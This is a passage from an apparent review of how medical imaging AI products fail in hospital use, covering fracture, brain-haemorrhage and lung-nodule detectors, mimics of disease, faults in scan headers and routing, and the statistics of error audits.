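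On the 400 Adelaide hips, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. One of the missed fractures was obvious, with the broken ends of the bone clearly out of line. This error did not show up in the subgroup table. Oakden-Rayner had sorted the fractures by how far the bone had moved, and the model's AUC was 1.000 for both moderate and severe displacement. If the team compared each group with the same 200 unbroken hips, the missed fracture must have scored higher than nearly all of them but below the 0.62 threshold, so a lower threshold might have caught it.

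Heatmaps suggested another possible cause. They tended to highlight Shenton's line, a smooth curve that runs along the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck to the pelvis and that a fracture often breaks. They seldom highlighted the outer edge of the neck, even where the break was plain. In the missed case, the displaced pieces happened to form a curve that looked intact, which may have led the model to classify the hip as unbroken. The team accepts that one error is too little evidence for this explanation. Auditors could test it by comparing how often the model misses other displaced fractures with and without such a curve.

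### Six hips with abnormal bones

While reviewing the ten errors, Oakden-Rayner noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones or joints. The team rechecked all 400 images and found six with such abnormalities. These were either Paget's disease, which thickens and deforms bone, or a badly deformed head of the thigh bone. The model was wrong on 50% of these six images, compared with 2.5% overall.

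The 50% error rate for abnormal bones comes from three errors in six cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about five to 35 times the overall error rate.

Chance alone probably does not explain the pattern, but it is more plausible than it first appears. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, a particular group of six would have contained three or more of them about once in 4,600 tries. This assumes that someone chose the group before seeing the errors. A radiologist looking through errors may group them by patient age, leg position, image quality and dozens of other features. With 100 unrelated groups of six, the chance that at least one contains three or more errors is about 2%. The chance that at least one contains two or more, an error rate of 33% or higher, is about 55%.

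Knowing the errors can also affect which patients are included in the group. A radiologist who has just seen the model fail on three deformed hips may set the threshold for deformity where those three qualify. If six milder cases that the model classified correctly had also counted, the error rate would have been 3 in 12 (25%) instead of 3 in 6 (50%). Reviewers also notice groups in which the error rate happens to be high, so the first estimate will on average be too high even when the problem is real.

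Fresh cases remove these problems if the team settles the definition first and a radiologist applies it without seeing the model's output. The Adelaide team already had suitable images. Its 400 hips came from a set of 4,577, and the rest would include about 60 more cases if abnormal bones were equally common there. An error rate of 50% in 60 cases would have a confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%. The team ran the model on the full set and reported overall accuracy, but did the subgroup analysis only on the 400.

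Oakden-Rayner and colleagues answer that an audit is meant to find possible dangers, not to prove a statistical effect. This is a good reason to publish a pattern based on six cases, since waiting for certainty could expose patients to a known risk, but it does not make 50% a reliable estimate. Liu and colleagues also say that subgroup findings need confirmation in a larger sample, and they would consider excluding patients with deformed hips only if the problem is confirmed. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* was less careful. It described both findings as failure modes and said the model could not diagnose "obviously broken bones", although the study reported one such fracture.

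### A local test before purchase

The results at Stanford suggest that a hospital should test a product on its own patients before using it. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) tried to make this practical in *The Challenge Dataset* by using a small test set with many difficult cases. They worked at Trillium Health Partners, a group of community hospitals in Ontario that was considering a product to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists could read the abnormal ones first.

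The method has five steps. The hospital defines the intended use, lists the kinds of difficult case that matter, calculates how many images it needs, collects and labels them, and then runs the model and has a radiologist review the errors.

The number of images depends on how large a drop in performance the hospital wants to rule out. The developer reported a sensitivity of about 95%. If that is the true sensitivity, the hospital needs 68 abnormal X-rays for an 80% chance of confirming that it is above 85%, and 19 for the same chance of confirming that it is above 70%. The team used the 85% limit for ordinary X-rays and lower limits for rare findings, and ended up with 410 images. These were the 250 most recent X-rays and 160 selected cases, including 40 pneumothoraces, half of them with chest tubes.

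| Test images | Number of images | Product's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | Not stated | 95.9% |
| Most recent X-rays | 250 | 75.2% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50% |
| A single abnormality | 20 | 50% |

Specificity on the recent X-rays was 82.9%, compared with the developer's 93.4%. The drop in sensitivity on those X-rays is well beyond the margin of error. The results for the small groups are much less precise. With 20 images, a sensitivity of 50% has a confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. Apart from some poor-quality images, the selected cases were all abnormal, so they could not show which kinds of normal X-ray cause false alarms.

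Some of the misses may have occurred because the product was built to detect ten conditions of the lungs, the lining around them and the centre of the chest, while the hospital wanted to sort X-rays by whether they showed any abnormality. To find unusual cases, the team searched reports for terms that included "mastectomy", "bullet" and a type of bone damage. Missing these is not a malfunction if the product was never meant to detect them, but the hospital still needs to know that it can miss them before relying on a "normal" result.

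One error the radiologist found is harder to excuse. The product missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency, and so did three comparison models that the team had trained on public collections. The radiologist also found that the product detected a very small pneumothorax that two of the comparison models missed.

One radiologist did this review with access to the X-rays, the reports and the models' outputs. Seeing a model's output can sway a radiologist's judgment. Sanayei and colleagues cite mammography studies in which radiologists who used error-prone detection software missed more suspicious findings than those who worked without it. Reviewers don't need to know whether the model got a case wrong to check its label, so auditors can settle the labels first with a blinded second read, then look for patterns in the cases the model got wrong.

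### Cost and responsibility

The 410 images were about 1% of the 40,000 chest X-rays taken each year at the Ontario hospitals. Sanayei and colleagues estimated that radiologists who set aside suitable cases during normal work would collect more than 80% of the set in six months and 96% in a year. The rest, mostly rare findings, would require images from three years. They suggested 1% a year as a rule of thumb for how fast a hospital can build such a set, but had not checked it elsewhere.

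Small hospitals would take longer to collect enough images, because the number needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of the hospital. One that takes 10,000 X-rays a year would need about four years to collect the same set. The estimate covers the time needed to find enough cases but not the hours that radiologists spend labelling and reviewing them. In the thesis, Oakden-Rayner concedes that detailed labelling and audits are time-consuming but argues that no reliable automatic alternative existed in 2021. Reusing one local test set for several products would reduce the work.

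It is also unclear who should do the work. Developers know the model and its training data, but they may not see how it performs in a particular hospital, and they have a commercial interest in a good result. Hospitals have the patients but often lack staff who understand both the medicine and the software. The published hip-fracture audit was not independent, because Oakden-Rayner had helped develop the model and also defined the fracture subgroups and reviewed the errors.

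Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share responsibility for the audit, but acknowledge that it is still unclear who should conduct it. Sharing responsibility can easily lead each side to expect the other to do the work. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists was more specific in 2020, recommending that each imaging department or practice appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its AI systems regularly. Liu and colleagues note that clinicians with that training are rare.

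## 2021 to 2026: what reviewers found in products tested on hospital scans

Hospitals were already buying commercial products by the time of the hip-fracture audit, and several groups reviewed how those products failed on ordinary patients. Most groups ran a product on stored scans, compared its output with a reference standard and counted the errors by apparent cause. These counts show what a product confuses with disease but seldom how often, because most reviewers looked for the cause only in the scans the product got wrong.

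### Brain haemorrhage in 44 British hospitals

Doctors use CT to look for bleeding inside the skull after a head injury or a suspected stroke, because fresh blood looks brighter than brain. Medica, a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for British hospitals, has used a product called qER since late 2020 to mark scans with a suspected bleed so that they are read sooner. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) covers a random sample of head CTs from 44 hospitals, taken between September 2023 and January 2024. Removing duplicates left 1,315 patients.

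| | Auditor: bleed | Auditor: no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| qER flags the scan | 96 | 69 |
| qER does not flag it | 16 | 1,134 |

The auditors attributed 21 of the 69 false positives to motion artefact, 15 to tumours, 14 to calcified structures and 10 to venous sinuses, the large veins that drain the brain. They attributed two more to aneurysms, one to a dense tentorium (the membrane above the cerebellum) and one to brain swelling. The other five had no known cause. Of the 16 missed bleeds, nine were subarachnoid (in the fluid-filled space around the brain), four were subdural (under the brain's outer membrane) and three were in the brain itself. The auditors described eight of the nine subarachnoid bleeds as "small" or "tiny" and none of the 16 as significant.

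The reference standard for each scan was the opinion of one radiologist from a team of 30. The radiologist looked at the scan first, but saw the original report and qER's output before giving a verdict. A radiologist who overlooked a faint bleed would probably have accepted a negative result from qER, so the true number of misses may be higher. The sample left out scans that qER had failed to process. Employees of Medica and of qER's manufacturer, Qure.ai, were among the authors.

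qER's sensitivity in the audit was 85.7% and its specificity 94.3%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis published in October 2026, pooled 51 studies of such software and arrived at 94.5% and 95.3%. Small bleeds may have been more common in Medica's unselected scans than in many of those studies.

### What looks like blood on a head CT

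CT measures density in Hounsfield units, with water at 0. According to *Virtual non-calcium dual-energy CT*, fresh blood usually measures 50 to 65 units and calcification 70 to 200. Radiologists can safely call anything above 100 calcification, but the densities of fainter deposits overlap with those of blood. Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, note that thick slices add to the problem, because in a 5-millimetre slice a small calcification blends with the brain around it and can look just like a small bleed.

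Radiologists recognise most calcifications by their position. Harmless ones tend to form in the pineal gland, in the choroid plexus (the tissue that makes brain fluid) and in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, often on both sides. If an earlier scan shows the same spot, it is not a fresh bleed. If there is no such scan, a dual-energy CT, which uses two X-ray energies, can distinguish calcium from blood. In an example from Geneva, a product flagged the calcified basal ganglia on the right and ignored the matching ones on the left, although the symmetry would have suggested to a radiologist that they were harmless. Calcium can also collect in the scar of an old stroke. *Expert-level detection of acute intracranial hemorrhage on head computed tomography*, a 2019 study, explains that such a scar can be told from a fresh bleed by the shrunken brain tissue around it.

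Some tumours, such as meningiomas, are as dense as fresh blood. A meningioma is usually rounded and attached to the brain's lining, grows so slowly that it looks much the same on a scan from a year earlier, and brightens when the patient receives contrast dye.

Venous sinuses look bright because they contain blood, and brighter still in a dehydrated patient, whose blood is more concentrated. *Cerebral venous thrombosis* says the arteries will look equally dense in such a patient, so radiologists can check them. Brain swelling has a similar effect because the swollen brain darkens, which makes the vessels and membranes beside it seem bright, as if blood had spread around the brain. *Pseudo-subarachnoid haemorrhage due to chronic hypoxaemia* cites a series of 26 comatose patients with swollen brains who had been diagnosed with subarachnoid bleeding from their CTs. Spinal taps found no sign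 of bleeding in any of them. The patient's history helps, since many such patients have recently been resuscitated after a cardiac arrest.

Patient movement during a scan causes streaks and doubled edges, and a bright streak beside the skull can look like a thin layer of blood. Dense bone and metal cause similar streaks, called beam hardening. Blood would follow anatomical boundaries, so radiologists look for streaks that run straight across them, and can repeat the scan if they are still unsure.

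### A share of errors is not an error rate

Motion accounted for 30% of qER's false positives, more than any other cause. Pettet and colleagues do not say how many of the 1,203 patients without a bleed moved during the scan, so readers cannot work out how often qER wrongly flags scans with motion, or whether motion is the feature it handles worst.

*Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI* found motion in 7% of brain MRI scans. If the share was the same here, 84 of the 1,203 scans had motion, and qER raised a false alarm because of it in 21 of them, or 25%. The table repeats the calculation for two other causes. It assumes harmless calcification in 60% of patients, since *Prevalence of brain calcifications in a Brazilian cohort* puts the figure at up to 50% to 70%, and its 2% for dense tumours is a guess.

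| Cause | False positives | Share of all 69 | Assumed share of scans with the feature | Scans with the feature | False-positive rate from that cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 21 | 30% | 7% | 84 | 25% |
| Dense tumour | 15 | 22% | 2% | 24 | 63% |
| Calcification | 14 | 20% | 60% | 722 | 2% |

Tumours and calcifications caused almost the same number of errors, but on these assumptions qER flagged most of the tumours and hardly any of the calcifications. A manager can still use each cause's share of the errors to see how many false alarms would disappear if the manufacturer solved that problem. But a radiologist looking at a flagged scan of a restless patient needs to know how often qER wrongly flags such scans.

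The result depends heavily on the assumed share of scans with motion. CT is faster than MRI, so fewer patients may move, but injured patients may be harder to keep still. In *Effect of spineboard and headblocks on the image quality*, 10% of 212 head CTs from trauma patients had artefacts of some kind that hampered judgement. If 10% of Medica's scans had motion, the false-positive rate on those scans would be 17.5%. If 30% did, it would be about 6%, the same as qER's overall false-positive rate, and motion would not be a weakness.

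Auditors can replace the assumption with an estimate without reviewing every scan. If they checked a random 200 of the 1,134 scans that qER correctly left unflagged and found motion in 12 (6%), they would estimate about 68 scans with motion in the whole group. Adding the 21 false positives with motion would bring the total to 89, so qER's false-positive rate on scans with motion would be 21 in 89, or 24%. Auditors should mix the false positives into the sample and hide qER's output during the check.

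Reviewers also need to choose the right comparison group. Kiefer and colleagues tested a Siemens product on 432 head CTs in Erlangen, Germany, and found motion in 18% of the 39 false positives and 16% of the 51 true positives. They concluded that motion did not explain the false positives. But the true positives were patients with a bleed, who are often confused and may move more than others, and this could have raised the rate of motion in that group. The 341 scans that the product correctly left unflagged would have been a better comparison.

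In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, a Sydney study by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023), a neuroradiologist graded the artefacts in all 527 scans, so the true rates of false alarms can be calculated. The product, VeriScout, flagged 2 of the 89 scans with metal artefact and no bleed (2%) and 14 of the other 360 scans without a bleed (4%). Metal artefact therefore did not raise the false-alarm rate overall. Both false alarms in scans with metal artefact came from the 17 where it was severe (12%), but two errors in 17 could easily be chance.

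*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 mammography study, reports 304 false marks by the software, including 33 on coarse calcifications and 29 on masses. Although these counts are similar, the rates of false marks differed greatly, because all 33 marks on coarse calcifications were false, compared with 29 of the 121 marks on masses.

### The same mimics in three hospital groups

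Shares also make hospitals hard to compare, because a rise in one cause lowers the share of all the others. The next table therefore gives false positives per 1,000 scans without a bleed. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of qER on 682 trauma patients in Poitiers, France. The reference standard was the readings of two radiologists who had not seen qER's output. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested a product from Aidoc on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva, with the senior radiologist's final report as the reference standard.

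| Cause | UK, qER | Poitiers, qER | Geneva, Aidoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 17 (21 scans) | 15 (9) | 9 (16) |
| Tumours and other dense masses | 12 (15) | 12 (7) | 9 (16) |
| Calcification | 12 (14) | 27 (16) | 5 (10) |
| Venous sinuses and other vessels | 8 (10) | 10 (6) | 5 (10) |
| Thick or dense membranes | 1 (1) | Not listed | 19 (35) |
| Other or unknown | 7 (8) | 14 (8) | 8 (14) |
| All false positives | 57 (69) | 79 (46) | 55 (101) |

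Tumours accounted for 12 of qER's false positives per 1,000 scans in both the UK and Poitiers, although they made up 22% of all false positives in the UK and 15% in Poitiers. The rates for calcification differ more. The patients or software versions may have been different, or the reviewers may have sorted the errors differently. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* shows calcified membranes as typical false positives, which one reviewer could count under calcification and another under membranes. Hospitals need to agree on the categories before comparing tallies.

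In Geneva, thickening of the falx, the membrane that separates the two halves of the brain, or of the tentorium caused 35 false positives. The product also missed 19 fresh subdural bleeds that were 2 to 5 millimetres thick, most of them along the same two membranes. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the thin bleeds but also flag more thick membranes, so the developer would have to improve how the software distinguishes them.

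Pedrini and colleagues also give the number of bleeds of each type, so readers can calculate a miss rate for each. The product missed 27 of 65 purely subdural bleeds (42%) and 15 of 70 purely subarachnoid ones (21%), but only 3 of 130 cases with several types of bleed. In the UK audit, most of the missed bleeds were subarachnoid, but the audit does not give the number of patients who had one, so readers cannot tell whether qER was especially bad at finding them.

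### Do mimics point to missing training examples?

If a product keeps mistaking the same harmless structure for disease, its training set probably contained too few examples of that structure labelled as harmless. AuntMinnie's *How imaging AI developers can avoid pitfalls when testing algorithms* gives some direct support for this. It reports that developers have commonly excluded scans with motion artefact from training sets. It also shows a CT on which software mistook a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain, for a broken rib because the tube ran alongside the bone. A radiologist recognised the shunt by following it through the other slices.

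The Sydney results show why this explanation should not be assumed. VeriScout's developers had removed all scans taken after brain surgery from its training data, but the product found all 20 bleeds in the 45 such scans in the test and raised one false alarm among the other 25. *Deep learning in neurosurgery* reports that a different product, Aidoc's, was less accurate in patients who had had neurosurgery. A gap in the training data is therefore a reason to test the product on the missing group, but does not prove that it will fail on that group.

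More training examples may not help if the image lacks information that a radiologist would use. Most of these products read one scan at a time, without the patient's history or earlier images. If a faint calcification and a small bleed look identical in a slice, the software can't tell them apart without the earlier scan, a thinner slice or a scan at a second X-ray energy.

### Spine fractures on which radiologists disagreed

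*Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (Sung, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested CINA-CSpine, a product that looks for fresh fractures in neck CTs. The reference standard was stricter than the one in the UK audit. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the report, each other's answers or the product's output, and a third settled their disagreements. The test included 155 patients with a fresh fracture and 173 without one. The product missed 15 fractures and raised 14 false alarms.

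Six of the false alarms came from worn or thinned bone, three from old fractures and three from artefacts. Wear produces bony spurs and irregular edges that can resemble a loose fragment, but a spur has a smooth outline and sits at the edge of a joint. An old fracture has smooth, dense edges where the bone has healed, whereas a fresh break is a sharp dark line. Knowing whether the patient has just been injured also helps. None of the missed fractures was longer than 10 millimetres. In nine, the bone had not moved, and in three, severe streaks or motion obscured the break.

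The first two radiologists had disagreed on 25 of the 328 patients. Those 25 accounted for seven of the 15 missed fractures and three of the 14 false alarms.

| | First two radiologists agreed | First two radiologists disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures missed | 8 of 141 (6%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| False alarms | 11 of 162 (7%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |

When errors cluster in cases where radiologists disagree, the labels are in doubt. Each of the seven missed fractures was labeled positive because two of three radiologists saw a break, and no MRI or later scan confirmed it. Some of the seven may not be fractures. The same applies to the seven disputed fractures that the product flagged, which counted as correct detections, so correcting the labels could raise or lower its score.

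Disagreement can also mean that a real fracture is hard to see. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave 300 X-rays from mock exams to 26 newly qualified radiologists and to a French product, Smarturgences. Two consultants had checked the answers, using later scans where these existed. The product misread 14 (9%) of the 148 images that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly, and 10 (50%) of the 20 that most of them misread. One of those 20 showed an ankle injury that all 26 radiologists and the product missed. Only further evidence, such as a follow-up scan, can distinguish a hard case from a wrong label.

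Sung and colleagues report that the product answered 15 of the 25 disputed cases correctly, compared with 12 and 13 for the two radiologists, and suggest that it could help with difficult scans. The comparison favours the product because the team selected cases that at least one of the two radiologists had got wrong or could not decide, so the radiologists' scores were bound to be close to half. The team also excluded eight patients for whom three radiologists could not settle on an answer, which probably raised the product's overall score.

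A dispute can also be about definitions. In the 2019 haemorrhage study, one of the four scans counted as false positives at one threshold showed a real subdural bleed. The reviewers had labelled the scan negative because the bleed looked old.

### Checking whether one site has more errors

A cluster of errors at one hospital suggests a problem with the cohort, because the patients, scanners or labels there may differ from those in the training data. The spine study shows why reviewers must count the patients as well as the errors. One American company that reads scans remotely supplied 127 of the 155 fractures, so it also accounted for 12 of the 15 that the product missed. The product found 91% of the company's fractures, the same as at a Californian hospital. A French company supplied only six fractures, and the product found five. With so few cases, the product's true sensitivity there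 could be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%, so the study could not have detected a serious problem at that site.

### Normal anatomy mistaken for lung cancer

In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) ran a Samsung product on 5,722 consecutive chest X-rays requested by family doctors in Sheffield. A nodule is a spot under 30 millimetres across that may be an early cancer. They compared its results with the radiologists' reports and with cancer diagnoses by the hospital's specialist team, which had recorded 92 cancers by six months after the last X-ray.

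Measured against those diagnoses, the product raised 943 false alarms, on 17% of the X-rays without cancer. Normal anatomy contributed to 69.9% of them, other diseases to 31.2% and technical factors to 4.8%, with some having more than one cause. The radiologists raised 110 false alarms and found slightly more of the cancers. If every alarm had led to a CT scan, 999 patients would have had one because of the product and 171 because of the radiologists.

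Maiter and colleagues and Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025), in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, show examples of the mimics.

| Mimic | What the software may take it for | What helps a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first rib | A nodule in the upper lung | It is always in the same place, usually on both sides |
| Nipple | A round nodule in the lower lung | There is a matching spot on the other side; a repeat X-ray with metal nipple markers settles it |
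| Blood vessel pointing towards the detector | A small, dense nodule | It lies among branching vessels of similar width |
| Edge of the shoulder blade | A nodule or patch in the outer lung | The edge continues outside the lung; a repeat X-ray with the shoulders forward moves it away |
| Breast tissue | Infection at the base of the lung | The shadow extends beyond the chest wall and usually has a match on the other side |
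| Old rib fracture | A nodule | It lies on a rib and appears on earlier X-rays |
| Underexposed image | Fluid or a collapsed area at the base of the lungs | The whole image is too pale |

The Sheffield radiologists mentioned an earlier scan in 58.5% of their reports, while the product read each X-ray on its own.

Maiter and colleagues suspect that the training data led to the errors. Samsung had trained the product on 17,210 X-rays from one South Korean hospital. A fifth showed cancerous nodules and the rest were normal. Because none showed other lung diseases, the product could not learn that scars and old infections are not cancer. The researchers also suggest that differences between Korean and British patients may have contributed.

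The evidence for a population difference is weak, because the product did about as well in Sheffield as in four earlier test sets from South Korea, Germany and the United States. It found 61% of cancers in Sheffield, with 0.18 false marks per image, compared with 51% to 79% and 0.10 to 0.30 in the earlier sets. But cancer was much less common in Sheffield, where 1.6% of patients had it and 5.6% of alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 92% of alarms would be correct in a set where three-quarters of the X-rays show cancer, as in the earlier tests.

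Newer products raise fewer false alarms than older ones but still far more than radiologists do. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening*, published in March 2026, tested three of them on X-rays from health checks. They produced between 0.065 and 0.147 false positives per examination, compared with 0.002 for the radiologists who read the X-rays first. But all three products detected more of the suspected cancers than the radiologists did.

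A few of the Sheffield false alarms may have been early cancers. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues reviewed X-rays of patients who later developed lung cancer. In one case, a radiologist had reported the X-ray as normal, but the software marked a spot in the lower right lung, where a CT found advanced cancer almost four years later. The Sheffield follow-up was too short to catch such a case. But Tugwell-Allsup's team chose these patients because they had cancer, so these cases cannot show how many apparent false alarms turn out to be cancer.

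### Misses of faint disease and of untrained disease

A chest radiologist looking again at the X-rays could see 22 of the 34 cancers that the Sheffield team counted as missed. The other 12 were not visible, so they are weak evidence of how well the software works. About 14 of the 22 visible cancers were masses, which are larger than 30 millimetres and should be easier to see than nodules. Samsung's training set contained no masses. The product did its stated task of finding nodules, but a doctor would hardly expect it to miss a larger tumour.

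Shelmerdine and colleagues found the same kind of gap in Smarturgences. One X-ray showed a pelvis with Paget's disease, which also appeared among the hip-fracture model's errors. The bone was visibly enlarged and too dense, and 25 of the 26 radiologists recognised the disease, but the product marked the image as normal. Its developer had trained it to detect seven findings, including fractures and dislocations but not Paget's disease. Training it on more images of fractures would not correct this error. The developer could add the disease to the list, or change the result to read "none of the seven findings" so that nobody assumes the pelvis is normal.

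Products also miss disease that looks faint on a scan. *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, a 2026 study of two commercial products for lung CT, found that they missed 13% and 14% of nodules, mostly hazy ones called ground-glass opacities. Because both vendors' products had this weakness, one hospital's cohort or one company's training set is unlikely to fully explain it. These misses matter because persistent hazy nodules are more often cancerous than solid ones.

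Faint disease can be impossible to detect in a low-resolution image. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues, 2025) tested TRIA, a Brazilian product that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, on 1,045 X-rays from a hospital in São Paulo. TRIA shrinks each image to 75 by 75 pixels before classifying it. That is less than a tenth of the pixels in the 256-by-256 images on which Taylor and colleagues' radiologists had trouble seeing pneumothoraces. Radiologists who reviewed the findings TRIA missed often described them as "subtle" or "small", which is consistent with shrinking having removed detail.

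The reviewers described other errors as "doubtful" or "seen on lateral image only", which suggests a problem with the labels. A large language model had extracted these labels from the hospital's reports. A radiologist checked 300 of the reports and agreed with about 98% of the model's answers, but did not compare the labels with the images.

TRIA failed to identify 38 lung opacities (hazy or white areas), but it still marked 25 of those X-rays as abnormal, so a radiologist would have seen them early. The other 13 misses matter more for a sorting tool because TRIA did not mark those X-rays as abnormal. The error review did not classify the false positives, although the commercial version of TRIA wrongly flagged about 179 of the 568 normal X-rays.

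Castilla and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, also show one pneumothorax that TRIA detected in a patient without a chest drain. They take this as a sign that TRIA does not depend on drains. A single case is weak evidence, since the network in the chest-drain audit also detected many pneumothoraces in patients without drains.

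## 2020 to 2026: damaged, misrouted and unsuitable images

Many of the false alarms in the hospital reviews came from motion or metal streaks, which arise during the scan. Faults can also arise between the scanner and the model. A routing program chooses which model receives an image by reading the header of its DICOM file, which records details such as the body part and the pixel size. A fault in the header, the routing or the later processing can cause a good model to give a wrong answer or no answer.

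A machine or program with a wrong setting makes the same mistake on every image it handles. The resulting errors tend to cluster in one scanner, hospital or week, while errors caused by clinical mimics are spread more widely. Reviewers can confirm that a suspected fault caused an error by repairing the image, running the model again and checking that the error disappears.

| Fault | Pattern a reviewer would see | How to check |
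|---|---|---|
| Wrong series or body part | A model stops receiving images from one scanner, or its results make no anatomical sense | Compare the image with the header's description |
| Wrong pixel size in the header | Areas and volumes are off by a constant factor, and several tools fail on the same scan | Measure a structure of known size |
| Inverted greyscale | False positives and false negatives on most images from one machine | See whether air looks white |
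| Rotated or flipped image | Scattered large errors, often in the same direction | Turn the image upright and rerun the model |
| Cropped anatomy | Missed findings near the edge | Compare the model's copy with the original file |
| Wrong intensity scaling | Scores from one make of scanner all shift up or down, but their order barely changes | Compare the range of pixel values between machines |
| Duplicates | The same error appears several times, or results are unusually good for patients who are also in the training set | Search for repeated patients and dates |

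### Images that reach the wrong model

Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms more than 10,000 times a week and uses header tags to route scans to them. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero after the description of one type of MRI series changed and no longer matched the routing rule. The team noticed the problem by counting runs. A review of false positives and false negatives would have missed it, because the algorithm had not misread any scans. If the wording had changed on only one scanner in five, the count would have dropped by about a fifth, which could be mistaken for an ordinary dip in scan volume.

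Header text is unreliable partly because people enter much of it by hand, as *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* explains. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) checked 22,274 chest X-rays in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* and found that the series description stated the view in only 56.5% of them. Of those descriptions, 2.9% would have labelled a side view as a front view.

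*Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* reports the same mistake in MIMIC-CXR, as well as 421 reports with conflicting mentions of the patient's sex. Some of these may be dictation errors, but others may have been matched to the wrong patient, in which case the label does not describe the patient in the image.

Routing is harder for CT because one examination can include several versions of the same scan, with and without contrast dye. Wen, Quinsten and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization*, found that the header did not record the use of contrast for 413 of 963 series (43%) from their hospital in Essen, Germany, and for 105 of 113 (93%) in a public collection.

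Their software, Orchestrate, gets this information from the image instead. It locates organs on the scout image, a quick overview the scanner takes first, and determines which organs each series covers. Other networks then classify each series by its use of contrast and the sharpness of its reconstruction. Five radiology societies had recommended this general approach in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024).

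When the team asked Orchestrate for three kinds of scan, 217 of the 222 series it selected (97.7%) were correct. The radiologists reviewed only the selected series, so this figure does not show how many suitable ones the software missed. Orchestrate still takes the position of each slice from the header, so a wrong position there could cause errors.

Some software gives no result when it receives an unsuitable scan, which is safer than giving a plausible but wrong measurement. *AortaExplorer* describes a program for measuring the aorta that failed on 127 of 7,627 abdominal scans (1.7%). In most of these cases, staff had recorded the use of contrast incorrectly or the scan did not show the aorta.

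### Failures that cluster on one scanner

Another Mayo algorithm outlines the arteries that supply the brain. Its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, although the running average stayed below 5%. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. When the team pooled the year's cases, it found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners.

Cook and colleagues traced the failures to large images and thin slices, which the new scanners often produce. The scanner type alone did not explain the failures, because the algorithm handled some of these scans without trouble. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres, and began developing a new model. Meanwhile, specialists outline the arteries by hand in the excluded scans, which takes a median of 44 minutes instead of 19.

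A much larger study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* also found a cluster of failures on one scanner model. In *Technical Adequacy of Fully Automated Artificial Intelligence Body Composition Tools*, Pooler, Garrett and colleagues (2023) ran three tools that measure bone density, muscle and fat on 11,699 abdominal CT examinations from 777 outside institutions. The team counted results outside a plausible range as failures, then looked for the cause. At least one tool failed on 268 examinations (2.3%), and all three failed on 92.

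The most common identifiable cause was a header that gave the wrong dimensions for the voxels, the small blocks that make up a CT scan. Software calculates the area of a muscle by counting pixels and multiplying by the area of one pixel. If the header records 0.8-millimetre pixels as 1 millimetre wide, the muscle appears 56% larger than it is. Bone density does not depend on size in this way, but the distortion may have kept the bone tool from finding the right vertebra. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, assuming one cause per failure.

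| Tool | Failures | Wrong voxel size | Other known cause | No cause found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone | 256 | 81 (32%) | 23 (9%) | 152 (59%) |
| Muscle | 100 | 81 (81%) | 3 (3%) | 16 (16%) |
| Fat | 129 | 81 (63%) | 3 (2%) | 45 (35%) |

All three tools failed on each of the 81 examinations whose headers gave the wrong voxel size. The tools work independently, according to *Longitudinal evaluation of intra-patient changes in computed tomography-based body composition measures*, a 2026 study, so a simultaneous failure suggests a problem with the scan. The header error accounted for 88% of the examinations on which all three tools failed, but only 30% of those on which at least one failed. Correcting it would not have fixed most of the bone tool's failures.

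Of the 81 examinations, 80 came from the same scanner model. To find out whether that scanner model was at fault, a reviewer would also need to count how many of its examinations had correct headers. If many did, a setting at one hospital would be a more likely cause.

The 97.7% of examinations without a failure is not a measure of the tools' accuracy, because a wrong measurement can fall within the plausible range and a correct one can fall outside it if the patient is unusual. Some of the 152 unexplained bone failures may have been correct measurements of very weak or very dense bones. The 2026 version of the tools corrects shifts in the CT density scale and checks that the scan covers the right part of the body before measuring anything.

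### The bone-age stress test

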